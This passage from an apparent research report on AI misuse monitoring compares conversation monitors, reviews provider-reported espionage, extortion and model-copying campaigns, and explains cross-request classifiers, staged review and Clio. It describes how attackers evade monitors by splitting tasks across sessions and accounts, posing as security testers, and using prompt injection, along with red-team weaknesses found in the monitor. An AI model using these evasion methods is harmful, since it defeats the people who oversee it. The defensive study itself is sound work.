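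The monitors also scored conversations differently. The original one gives a language model the whole conversation and asks for a judgement. Its designers had left open how to add up evidence over time, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule of their own, a standard one called CUSUM:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio for turn i, and the monitor raises an alarm when G, a running sum that can't fall below zero, passes a threshold. Any such sum misses harm that lies only in the combination of turns. A keyword list scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, and the published figures combine the two.

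The test traffic differed most of all. DecomposedHarm has 582 harmful agent tasks and 583 harmless ones, so it can measure false alarms on harmless users. In the audit, 2,526 of the 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of them. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474, which gives the 15%. But all 3,474 appear to have been attacks too, which the model resisted. The 15% is therefore not a false positive rate in the usual sense, and the audit doesn't show how often the monitor would flag harmless users.

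This may also explain why the monitor, oddly, flagged a smaller share of successful attacks than of failed ones. An alarm was slight evidence that the attack had failed, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Bluntly worded attacks probably triggered both the monitor and the model's own refusals, while subtler ones got past both. Even if every conversation counts as misuse, the monitor's recall was still very poor, at 14%.

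Nobody has run both monitors on both sets of conversations, so we can't tell exactly how much each of these causes contributes to the gap between 93% and 12%. Pramod and colleagues do show that a change in scoring alone can have a large effect. They ran the original monitor's prompts on their own agent runs, and two of the prompts caught 94% and 95% of the harmful runs at a false positive rate of at most 10%. When they counted only runs first flagged between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, the scores fell to 14% and 26%.

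Most of the lost credit was for early flags, which DecomposedHarm counts as successes. An early flag prevents harm, but the monitor may be reacting to a sensitive subject without yet recognising the task. In a sample of 21 early flags, most fell on preparatory steps and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

Changing the type of attack had an equally large effect. When Pramod and colleagues tested prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction arrives through a tool's output instead of from the user, the AUC of one of the original prompts fell from 0.95 to 0.51. Even the good results on decomposition allow a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for automatic blocking.

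### When the pieces are in separate sessions

All these conversation monitors receive the related messages together. Liao and colleagues instead treated each piece as a separate session, so the defender first had to find the pieces that belonged together. They trained a small embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same task, even if their subjects differ. For each new request, the model retrieves the nearest earlier ones, and a language model judges the group.

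On reworded requests from Yueh-Han Chen's data, the ten nearest neighbours included about 65% of the other pieces of the same task. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, recall rose from 52% with one neighbour to 74% with five, and about 91% of the flags were correct in both cases. The 91% depends on the mix of harmful and harmless tasks in the test and would be much lower at a realistic base rate.

Similar-looking traffic made it harder to match pieces of the same task than unrelated traffic did. Among 50,000 real user messages, a piece's nearest neighbour belonged to the same task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added requests that resembled the pieces but served other tasks. Under the hardest conditions, the five retrieval models they compared found a correct neighbour for only 51% to 62% of harmful pieces, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. A wrong match can also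 hurt harmless users, because the judge may combine their unrelated requests into a task nobody intended.

### Two people who send the same five requests

Suppose a security engineer and an intruder each send the same five requests, word for word in the same order, and combine the answers. Only the engineer has permission to test the system, and examining the requests together can't reveal that.

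A stronger classifier can't separate engineers from intruders either, because embeddings, suspicion scores and the model's own answers all derive from the request text and add no information about the sender. Any rule based on the text alone therefore blocks both groups at the same rate. If 1,000 engineers and one intruder send these requests, a rule with a 95% chance of stopping the intruder will also block about 950 engineers.

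Verifying permission reduces the number of engineers blocked. Suppose that 90% of the engineers have registered their security work with the provider, and that an intruder has a 5% chance of passing as one of them, perhaps with a stolen account. Blocking only unregistered senders still stops the intruder 95% of the time, but it now blocks about 100 engineers instead of 950. Those still blocked are engineers who can't or won't register, such as independent researchers and people who don't want to identify themselves.

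Account history, timing and network routing can add evidence, but much more weakly. An old account with a steady record is more likely to belong to an engineer, and a burst of requests from a new account is somewhat more likely to come from an intruder. But many honest users have new accounts or work at odd hours, and intruders can take over old accounts.

If both people let an agent do the work, their requests are no longer identical. The context then includes the agent's tool output, which may identify the target system. The provider can compare that system with a list of those a registered engineer has permission to test. Without such a list, the provider can tell which system is the target but not whether its owner agreed to the test.

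The strongest evidence may be what happens after the requests. If someone breaks into a system, a report from its owner can establish which sender was the intruder. But the report arrives after the model has given all five answers, and the provider must still be able to find the requests to act on it.

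## Espionage and extortion campaigns that providers have reported

A campaign is a sustained operation by one actor, spread over many requests, sessions or accounts. A group that requests a thousand phishing emails aimed at the staff of the same few ministries is running a campaign, while a thousand strangers who each request one phishing email are not. Investigators recognise a campaign by the targets, tools, infrastructure (such as network addresses and payment cards), timing and purpose that its requests share.

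None of these is conclusive alone, because unrelated customers use the same VPN services and many intruders use the same free attack software, but several together can be convincing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a fake-news operation that one person in Bangladesh ran through 29 accounts. A custom program requested the same batch each time (15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts), so the requests shared a tool and a distinctive format as well as a purpose.

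One account can also carry requests from more than one actor. A hacktivist in the same report used stolen API keys, the codes software uses to identify itself as a paying customer, for a month. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so a provider that grouped requests only by account would have treated attacker and victim as one user.

Providers can use joint analysis to discover a campaign or to trace its extent once they know about it. They need it for discovery only if no single request or session would have stood out from ordinary traffic in time.

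### Data extortion against at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Many of the requests would have looked like security testing, and a standing instruction file described the user as testing networks under official support contracts. But the criminal also had Claude study stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and then write the ransom notes, requests that were hard to mistake for testing. Anthropic's illustrative reconstruction of a session summary lists extortion among the user's aims. A single-request classifier could therefore have found strong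 evidence of a crime within one session.

Anthropic nevertheless seems to have found the operation manually. It mentions in passing, in its description of a different case, that "ad hoc threat hunting" also identified this actor, which normally means that analysts searched without an alert to start from. The company doesn't say when the operation began, how many accounts it used or what connected the attacks on the 17 victims. The instruction file would have been an obvious link, since it supplied context for every interaction.

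Anthropic banned the accounts, gave technical indicators to partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. The decision to build one suggests that the content was recognisable but that Anthropic had not yet trained a system to detect it. Joint analysis probably helped to count the victims, but the case does not show that it was needed to discover the activity.

The report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whom Anthropic found using Clio, its tool that groups summaries of many conversations. A North Korean group had opened four accounts. Automated checks banned two of them before the group sent any prompts, and it then abandoned the other two. The accounts used infrastructure that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, so Anthropic could link them to the group without reading any conversations. Anthropic also searched manually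 and found a Chinese group whose campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications and government systems had lasted nine months.

### Espionage against about thirty targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that Brown and colleagues summarise. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

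The operators claimed to be employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software decomposed the attack into small technical tasks, each of which, Anthropic writes, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software also tracked the attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions, so no session needed to contain the whole plan.

The description may overstate how innocent the individual tasks were. According to the same report, Claude also sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which a defensive tester would have little reason to request. Some sessions probably contained more evidence of misuse than others.

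Anthropic's account leaves the cause of the first alert less clear than later summaries suggest. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" in mid-September 2025, after the role-play had hidden the group for long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic doesn't say whether an automated system or an analyst noticed the attack, or whether "sustained" refers to the volume on one account or to a pattern across several. The traffic peaked at several operations per second, which a limit on each account's request rate could flag without comparing any content. Brown and colleagues credit the identification to evidence combined from separate sessions. This fits Anthropic's description of the investigation, but that description doesn't explain the first alert.

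The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used request volumes and timing to help work out how much of the operation ran without human direction. Claude sometimes gave the attackers credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results, and a break-in that an agent reports in a log may not have happened.

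Anthropic doesn't give a start date or the number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked undetected. Afterwards the company improved its cybersecurity classifiers and started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It was also developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations. Anthropic evidently expected improvements in both single-request screening and joint analysis to help.

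### An operation against roughly fifty organisations

The largest espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. The group took student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

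The group ran several lines of work in parallel. In a single request, it might ask Claude to examine part of a security product's code, list systems exposed to the internet, or summarise a public military document. A lead agent often divided the work among many subagents, which would have made each request narrower. Security researchers and analysts send similar requests every day.

But the group also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, and loaded them into later sessions so that the agents could resume where they had stopped. This can help a single-request classifier, because when an agent starts a session by reading a list of victims and their passwords, that session's context contains much of the campaign. The context of a subagent that receives only a narrow task contains far less of it.

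Shared tools and infrastructure, along with the saved campaign records, linked the lines of work. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't say what first drew its attention, how many accounts the group used or how long the operation lasted, although one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a single month. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses the case to explain why monitoring across requests is needed. The case illustrates that need well, but Anthropic hasn't said that it found the group this way.

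Better single-request classifiers might also have stopped part of the work. All the cyber operations in the report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some activity.

The speed of attacks is another difficulty. The same report covers extortion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can reduce the number of later victims, but it ends too late to protect the first ones. The affiliates also moved their work onto AI accounts stolen from victims, and used one stolen key for roughly three weeks.

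The report's plainest example of evidence missing from single requests is a fraud case. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played some 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic writes that the deception and the charges "were not visible from inside any exchange". Examining the exchanges together would reveal their scale, but an honest companion app could produce much the same traffic. The decisive evidence was outside the conversations, in the studio's advertising, which described the service as fully human.

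### Cases from OpenAI and Google

In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose operation it named ScopeCreep. The developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. Flags would therefore never accumulate on any one account. But successive versions of a program tend to resemble each other, so a detector could match them across accounts.

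OpenAI banned the whole cluster of accounts. TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's detection systems, which flagged unusual behaviour. That behaviour could have been a suspicious piece of code in one conversation or the succession of throwaway accounts. Only the second would have required joint analysis to detect.

The link can also come from outside the model's traffic. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers accounts that sought help with phishing and scripts, and their activity overlapped with groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such an address greatly narrows down who might be behind a request for a persuasive email or a short script, which could otherwise come from almost anyone.

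Google also had evidence from outside the prompts in the case of UNC6148, an unidentified group. According to SecurityBrief UK, the group used Gemini to look up email addresses and other account details, and Google later observed phishing attempts against those same accounts, aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google then disabled the group's assets. Looking up an address is an ordinary request, and comparing it with a thousand other lookups might have revealed little, but the later phishing was evidence that these lookups were part of an attack.

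Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. One such prompt resembles a security team's routine work, and a thousand sent from a template might too. Google doesn't say how it noticed the group, how long the activity lasted or how many accounts were involved. It says only in general terms that it disables malicious accounts.

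Google also found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown vulnerability. Based on the style of the code, it has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't believe the model was Gemini, in which case no analysis of Gemini's traffic could have detected the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that an actor may use different models at different stages, which would leave each provider with records of only part of the campaign.

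### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

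A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic concedes that such a prompt may seem benign alone. The evidence of misuse was that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to attribute the accounts to particular companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own services.

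Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it or when most of the copying began, but it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded to the three campaigns with new classifiers, tools for detecting coordinated accounts, and stricter verification. It also shared indicators with other companies.

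The copying continued on a larger scale. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The report gives enough figures for four companies to work out how busy an average account was:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
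|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | busiest day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

Several hundred requests a day is normal for a company's software, and six or thirteen is light use even for one person. A few accounts could have been much busier than these averages, but a limit on each account's volume would probably still have missed most of this traffic or blocked many ordinary customers.

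Linking the accounts also doesn't show who is behind them, because copiers usually buy access from proxy services that resell it to many customers at once. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and one proxy network mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts. Shared infrastructure can therefore identify the reseller, but identifying the copier requires the content and metadata of the requests.

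The case for analysing requests jointly is strongest for these campaigns, because the offence lies largely in the scale and purpose of the requests. Single requests still contained some evidence. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic has built a detector for attempts of this kind. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. A copier who avoided both shared infrastructure and telltale instructions would be much harder to detect.

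### Limits of the reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified, so readers can't use them to estimate how common campaigns are or what an average one looks like. OpenAI (2025) counted over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Recall can't be calculated from that count without knowing how many networks existed, since 40 would be 91% of 44 networks but 9% of 440. None of the reports includes a recall figure or the number of harmless customers that the same methods flagged.

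Providers have missed some campaigns that outsiders noticed first. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and it found many accounts belonging to North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities through public reporting. A provider could use such cases to estimate its recall. If outsiders independently identified ten campaigns on its service and it had already found six of them, its recall would be about 60%. The true figure would be lower, because outsiders probably find the conspicuous campaigns, which are also the easiest for the provider to detect.

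Commercial and political interests also affect which cases providers publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that attracted little or no engagement. One criticised American data centres, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI said it published the report to help industry, governments and the public identify and disrupt such attempts. It considered the campaigns significant because they revealed which arguments foreign operators were testing. Anthropic cited the February copying campaigns in support of export controls, and some of the September cases in support of retaining data. Each company had reasons to prefer these cases to others, although this does not make the findings false.

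Journalists have made the same complaint. When Google announced that someone had prompted Gemini over 100,000 times in an attempt to copy it, Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the announcement a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero". The article also called Google's talk of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded". According to TechInformed, Google's narrower argument is that the copying breaks its terms of service.

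Fortune (2026) asked how much of what Anthropic alleged is standard industry practice. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that distillation is a common and legitimate method. In September it defined illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised, industrial in scale and usually dependent on fraud. This definition answers part of the objection, since false identities and stolen payment cards are not standard practice, but it doesn't let outsiders check that the accounts belonged to the companies named.

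Some of these cases can be checked independently. Anthropic lists domains and network addresses for several of the operations it reported in September, which other organisations can compare with their own records, but it lists none for the operation against fifty organisations or in its November 2025 report. In July 2026 Microsoft separately described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. On model copying, Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees. This supports Anthropic's account, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) kept to the wording "allegedly malicious".

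A provider could test whether joint analysis was necessary by running the stored traffic of a known campaign through its single-request and cross-request classifiers, both set to the same false positive rate. It would then publish the share of requests each classifier flagged and whether the first flag came before the first harm. None of the reports includes such a comparison, and outside researchers can't make one without the traffic, which is why Brown and colleagues relied on simulated campaigns. The published cases therefore show that joining requests helped investigators identify actors, count victims and find further accounts. The case that it also helped them discover the misuse is good for model copying, plausible for the thirty-target espionage campaign and weak for the 2025 extortion.

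## How a cross-request classifier works

The most fully documented cross-request classifier is a research system that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 and tested on simulated traffic. It sorts requests from all accounts into clusters of related work as they arrive, and a language model judges a cluster only once enough suspicion has built up in it. Brown and colleagues assumed that an attacker can open any number of accounts, so the system groups requests by content, not by sender.

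### From one request to a judgement about a group

The monitor takes six steps for each new request:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model acting as a single-request classifier, gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centroid of every cluster, roughly the average of the embeddings already in it. If even the most similar centroid falls below a set similarity, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster, and that centroid shifts slightly towards it.
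4. The request and its score go into the cluster's buffer, a stored list of its suspicious requests. The monitor drops duplicates.
5. The monitor adds up the k highest scores in the buffer.
6. If the sum passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

The classifier adds up only the highest scores, because a full sum would eventually push every busy cluster past the threshold. If 5,000 harmless requests each scored 0.1, their full sum would be 500, but the four highest would add up to only 0.4. The buffer must also hold several requests above a minimum score, so one very suspicious request can't satisfy the group rule. Such a request can still trigger a review on its own if its score is just below the refusal threshold.

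Brown and colleagues instruct the reviewing model to give more weight to matching evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one session. They tell it to refuse when several sessions together form a coherent attack, but not just because a prompt mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. It must also ignore any instructions in the text under review, since an attacker could have planted them there.

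In this invented example, k is 4, the similarity threshold is 0.80, the sum must exceed 2.0, and a request needs a score of 0.70 to trigger a review by itself. All the requests in the cluster concern the same piece of software. For simplicity, the example leaves out the minimum score.

| Request | Account | Similarity to nearest centroid | Suspicion score | Sum of four highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
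| 1 | A | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Starts a new cluster |
| 2 | B | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Joins |
| 3 | C | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.10 | Joins |
| 4 | C | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.10 | Exact copy, dropped |
| 5 | D | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.50 | Joins |
| 6 | E | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1.50 | Joins, but scores too low to count |
| 7 | F | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.90 | Joins |
| 8 | G | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2.05 | Language model reviews |

No request scored above 0.60, so a single-request classifier with a threshold of 0.70 would have allowed all eight. The reviewing model reads request 8 with the four highest-scoring earlier ones, from accounts F, C, D and A. It doesn't receive the requests from B and E, so if B's request was an essential piece of the task, the model has to recognise the task without it.

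By the time of the review, the provider has answered the first seven requests. Refusing the eighth can stop the rest of an attack, but the attacker keeps the earlier answers.

### Why the monitor doesn't search the whole history

Suppose the provider has N earlier requests, each with an embedding of d numbers. Sorting them all into clusters again whenever a new request arrived would take on the order of d × N² operations. Comparing only the new request with every earlier one would take d × N. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares it with M centroids instead, which gives:

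cost per request = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

O notation describes how the amount of computation grows. O(1) is for the standard monitor, whose computation doesn't depend on the amount of other traffic. The term dM is for comparison with the centroids, and M log M is for sorting the results. C is the computation needed for a review by the language model, and q is 1 if the request triggers a review and 0 if it doesn't.

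With 10 million earlier requests, 1,000 numbers per embedding and 50,000 clusters, re-clustering every request would take about 10¹⁷ operations. Comparing the new request with every earlier one would take 10¹⁰, and comparing it with only the centroids takes about 5 × 10⁷, or 200 times fewer. An approximate index, which search engines use to avoid checking every item, could make searching the whole history somewhat faster than this suggests. That search would still require storing an embedding of every past request, whereas the stored state in Brown and colleagues' tests grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

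The review is the slow step, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of traffic, the delay stayed close to the standard monitor's. If a review took two seconds and 1% of requests needed one, each reviewed request would wait the full two seconds, but the average added delay across all requests would be 0.02 seconds.

### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues built their own distributed attack for the test. A weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, received a cybersecurity exercise and passed disguised pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents in separate sessions. The monitor could read only those agents' sessions. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37 to 40% with the agents' help, so the attack could evade a monitor and still solve some of the exercises.

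They inserted 50 such attack tasks at random into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and repeated the test with five fresh samples of harmless traffic. Both the standard monitor and the cross-request one used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make judgements. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused anything.

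| Harmless traffic | Monitor | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-request | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 10 times | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 100 times | Cross-request | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 times | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 times | Cross-request | 4.30% | 85.0% |
| 100 times | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |

Using several sessions helped at both traffic levels, though the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. To catch 85% of attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse about 9% of harmless conversations. The cross-request monitor caught a similar share while refusing roughly 3% with 10 times as much harmless traffic and 4.3% with 100 times as much. The standard monitor's rate of refusing harmless conversations doesn't rise with traffic, because it scores each request separately.

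The rule for adding up scores probably explains part of the decline. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores 0.6, a cluster of 5,000 harmless requests would contain about five with that score. The four highest scores would add up to 2.4, enough to trigger a review in the invented example without any attacker. High-scoring harmless requests also displace an attacker's lower-scoring requests from the evidence the reviewing model reads.

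Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls much faster. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations, so even if it flagged all 272 harmful ones, only 40% of its flags would be correct. At a rate of 4.30%, precision would be at most 19%.

Brown and colleagues also counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the 99th percentile, which describes the slowest detections, was 37.2 steps for the standard monitor and 25.4 for the other, about 30% lower. The second monitor also had higher recall, 85.0% compared with 68.3%. A missed attack counted as its full length, so part of the improvement came from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

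Real traffic could be harder to classify. The harmless conversations came from public records of coding agents and web assistants, which probably include few professional penetration testers. For the test, Brown and colleagues also treated the hacking exercises as forbidden, although a provider might well allow them. All 50 attack tasks split the work in the same way, so the recall figures may not apply to attackers who split it differently.

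Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user identities and 2,985 sessions. They found that pieces of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a buffer too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by drawing evidence from several related clusters and by ranking and deduplicating each buffer.

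The red-teamers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reused variants of it under new identities. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand words. The design can still fail against a determined attacker, and Sabolić and colleagues later defeated an adapted version of it.

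### Ten million sessions and one hundred attackers

Even the larger test had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. Suppose instead that a provider handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions. Even if it also caught all 100 malicious ones, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. At the 1.47% rate that Brown and colleagues measured, it would flag about 147,000 harmless sessions.

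Improving one classifier is unlikely to be enough. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one harmless session in 100,000, for half of the flags to be correct. Providers therefore use staged review, in which each stage more carefully examines only what the previous one flagged.

Suppose the first stage flags 90 of the 100 malicious sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. A stronger model reads these 10,090 sessions, keeps 90% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 malicious sessions and 100 harmless ones. Analysts could read all 181, of which about 45% would be malicious.

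This works well only if the stages make different mistakes. A penetration tester's session may look malicious to both models for the same reason. If the second model cleared only 90% of the harmless sessions, 1,000 would remain, and about 7% of the flags would be correct. Adding more stages of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the remaining cases depend on permission or identity, like the example of two people who send the same five requests.

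Staging also saves computing. In their study of classifiers that reuse a model's own activations, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the cost as:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. In their illustrative figures, a probe needs 0.1% as much computing as the main model, and the strongest classifier needs as much as the main model. If f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's computing instead of 100%. In their tests, the best first stages reduced computing by more than a factor of ten with little loss of performance.

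The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the weaker classifier screened out some of the strong one's false positives. But the strong classifier never examines what the first stage clears, so an attacker only needs to get past that stage. The two stages' misses also add up. In the example above, each stage had 90% recall, and together they missed 19 of the 100 malicious sessions.

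Grouping sessions before judging them also reduces the number of false flags. Suppose that the 10 million sessions fall into 50,000 clusters of about 200, and that the 100 malicious ones belong to five campaigns, each in its own cluster. If the provider judges clusters with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gets about 50 false flags instead of 10,000. Analysts can review 50 clusters fairly easily. But those clusters contain about 10,000 harmless sessions, so a provider that blocked whole clusters automatically would block about as many harmless sessions as it would without grouping.

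### Analysis after the fact

A provider can also store its traffic and analyse it hours or days later. It then has time to use slower models, regroup all the stored requests, and include those that arrived after the first suspicious one. In the invented cluster above, an overnight analysis could consider all eight requests, including the low-scoring ones from B and E, and any that followed. But it would run too late to block any of the answers, and an attack could be over by then. The intrusion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took only about three hours.

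Anthropic's Clio works in this way. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it turns stored conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

1. A language model extracts "facets" of each conversation, such as the task that the user wants done.
2. The system computes an embedding of one of these short descriptions, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into a chosen number of clusters around their averages.
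3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse by size, growth or average safety score.

For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic switches off both protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. Otherwise, the minimum number of accounts would hide an attacker who used only one or two. In these searches, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

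Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. Several of the groups had varied their format enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio clustered their conversations because the content was similar.

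Anthropic also uses Clio to check its other classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. They found systematic errors where the two disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider would struggle to find such patterns by reading a random sample of individual flags.

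Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test didn't measure how much misuse Clio finds. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. A campaign of 20 sessions among 10 million could easily disappear into a large cluster of similar harmless work. They also say that Anthropic doesn't take automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone.

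Hierarchical summarisation examines fewer people in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic applied it after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. This could be part of a software test or a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and the difference appears only over many requests.

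A language model first summarizes each request and its output in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), though the two together may run to hundreds of thousands. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can read them together and write a report on the overall pattern of use, typically for one user. In the report, the model assigns a level of harm and cites particular requests. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests misuse, they read the cited requests and a random sample of others, which can show whether the summaries were misleading.

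The method partly solves the problem of low-scoring pieces, because every request, however innocent it looks, contributes a summary. It can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't covered. But the provider has to know which requests to read together. If an attacker spreads a task over ten accounts and the provider hasn't already linked them, the result may be ten reports that each describe harmless work.

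Staff compared a sample of the summaries of single interactions with the original text and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the judgements about users but don't give the results. The worst confirmed misuse at the time, apart from known red-teamers, was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the method's early record doesn't show how well it would detect a skilled intruder.

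Immediate and delayed analysis can support each other. If an overnight run finds a new type of campaign, the provider could train a real-time classifier to recognise it. The real-time system can in turn select which of the day's traffic to examine more slowly.

### What providers run and what they disclose

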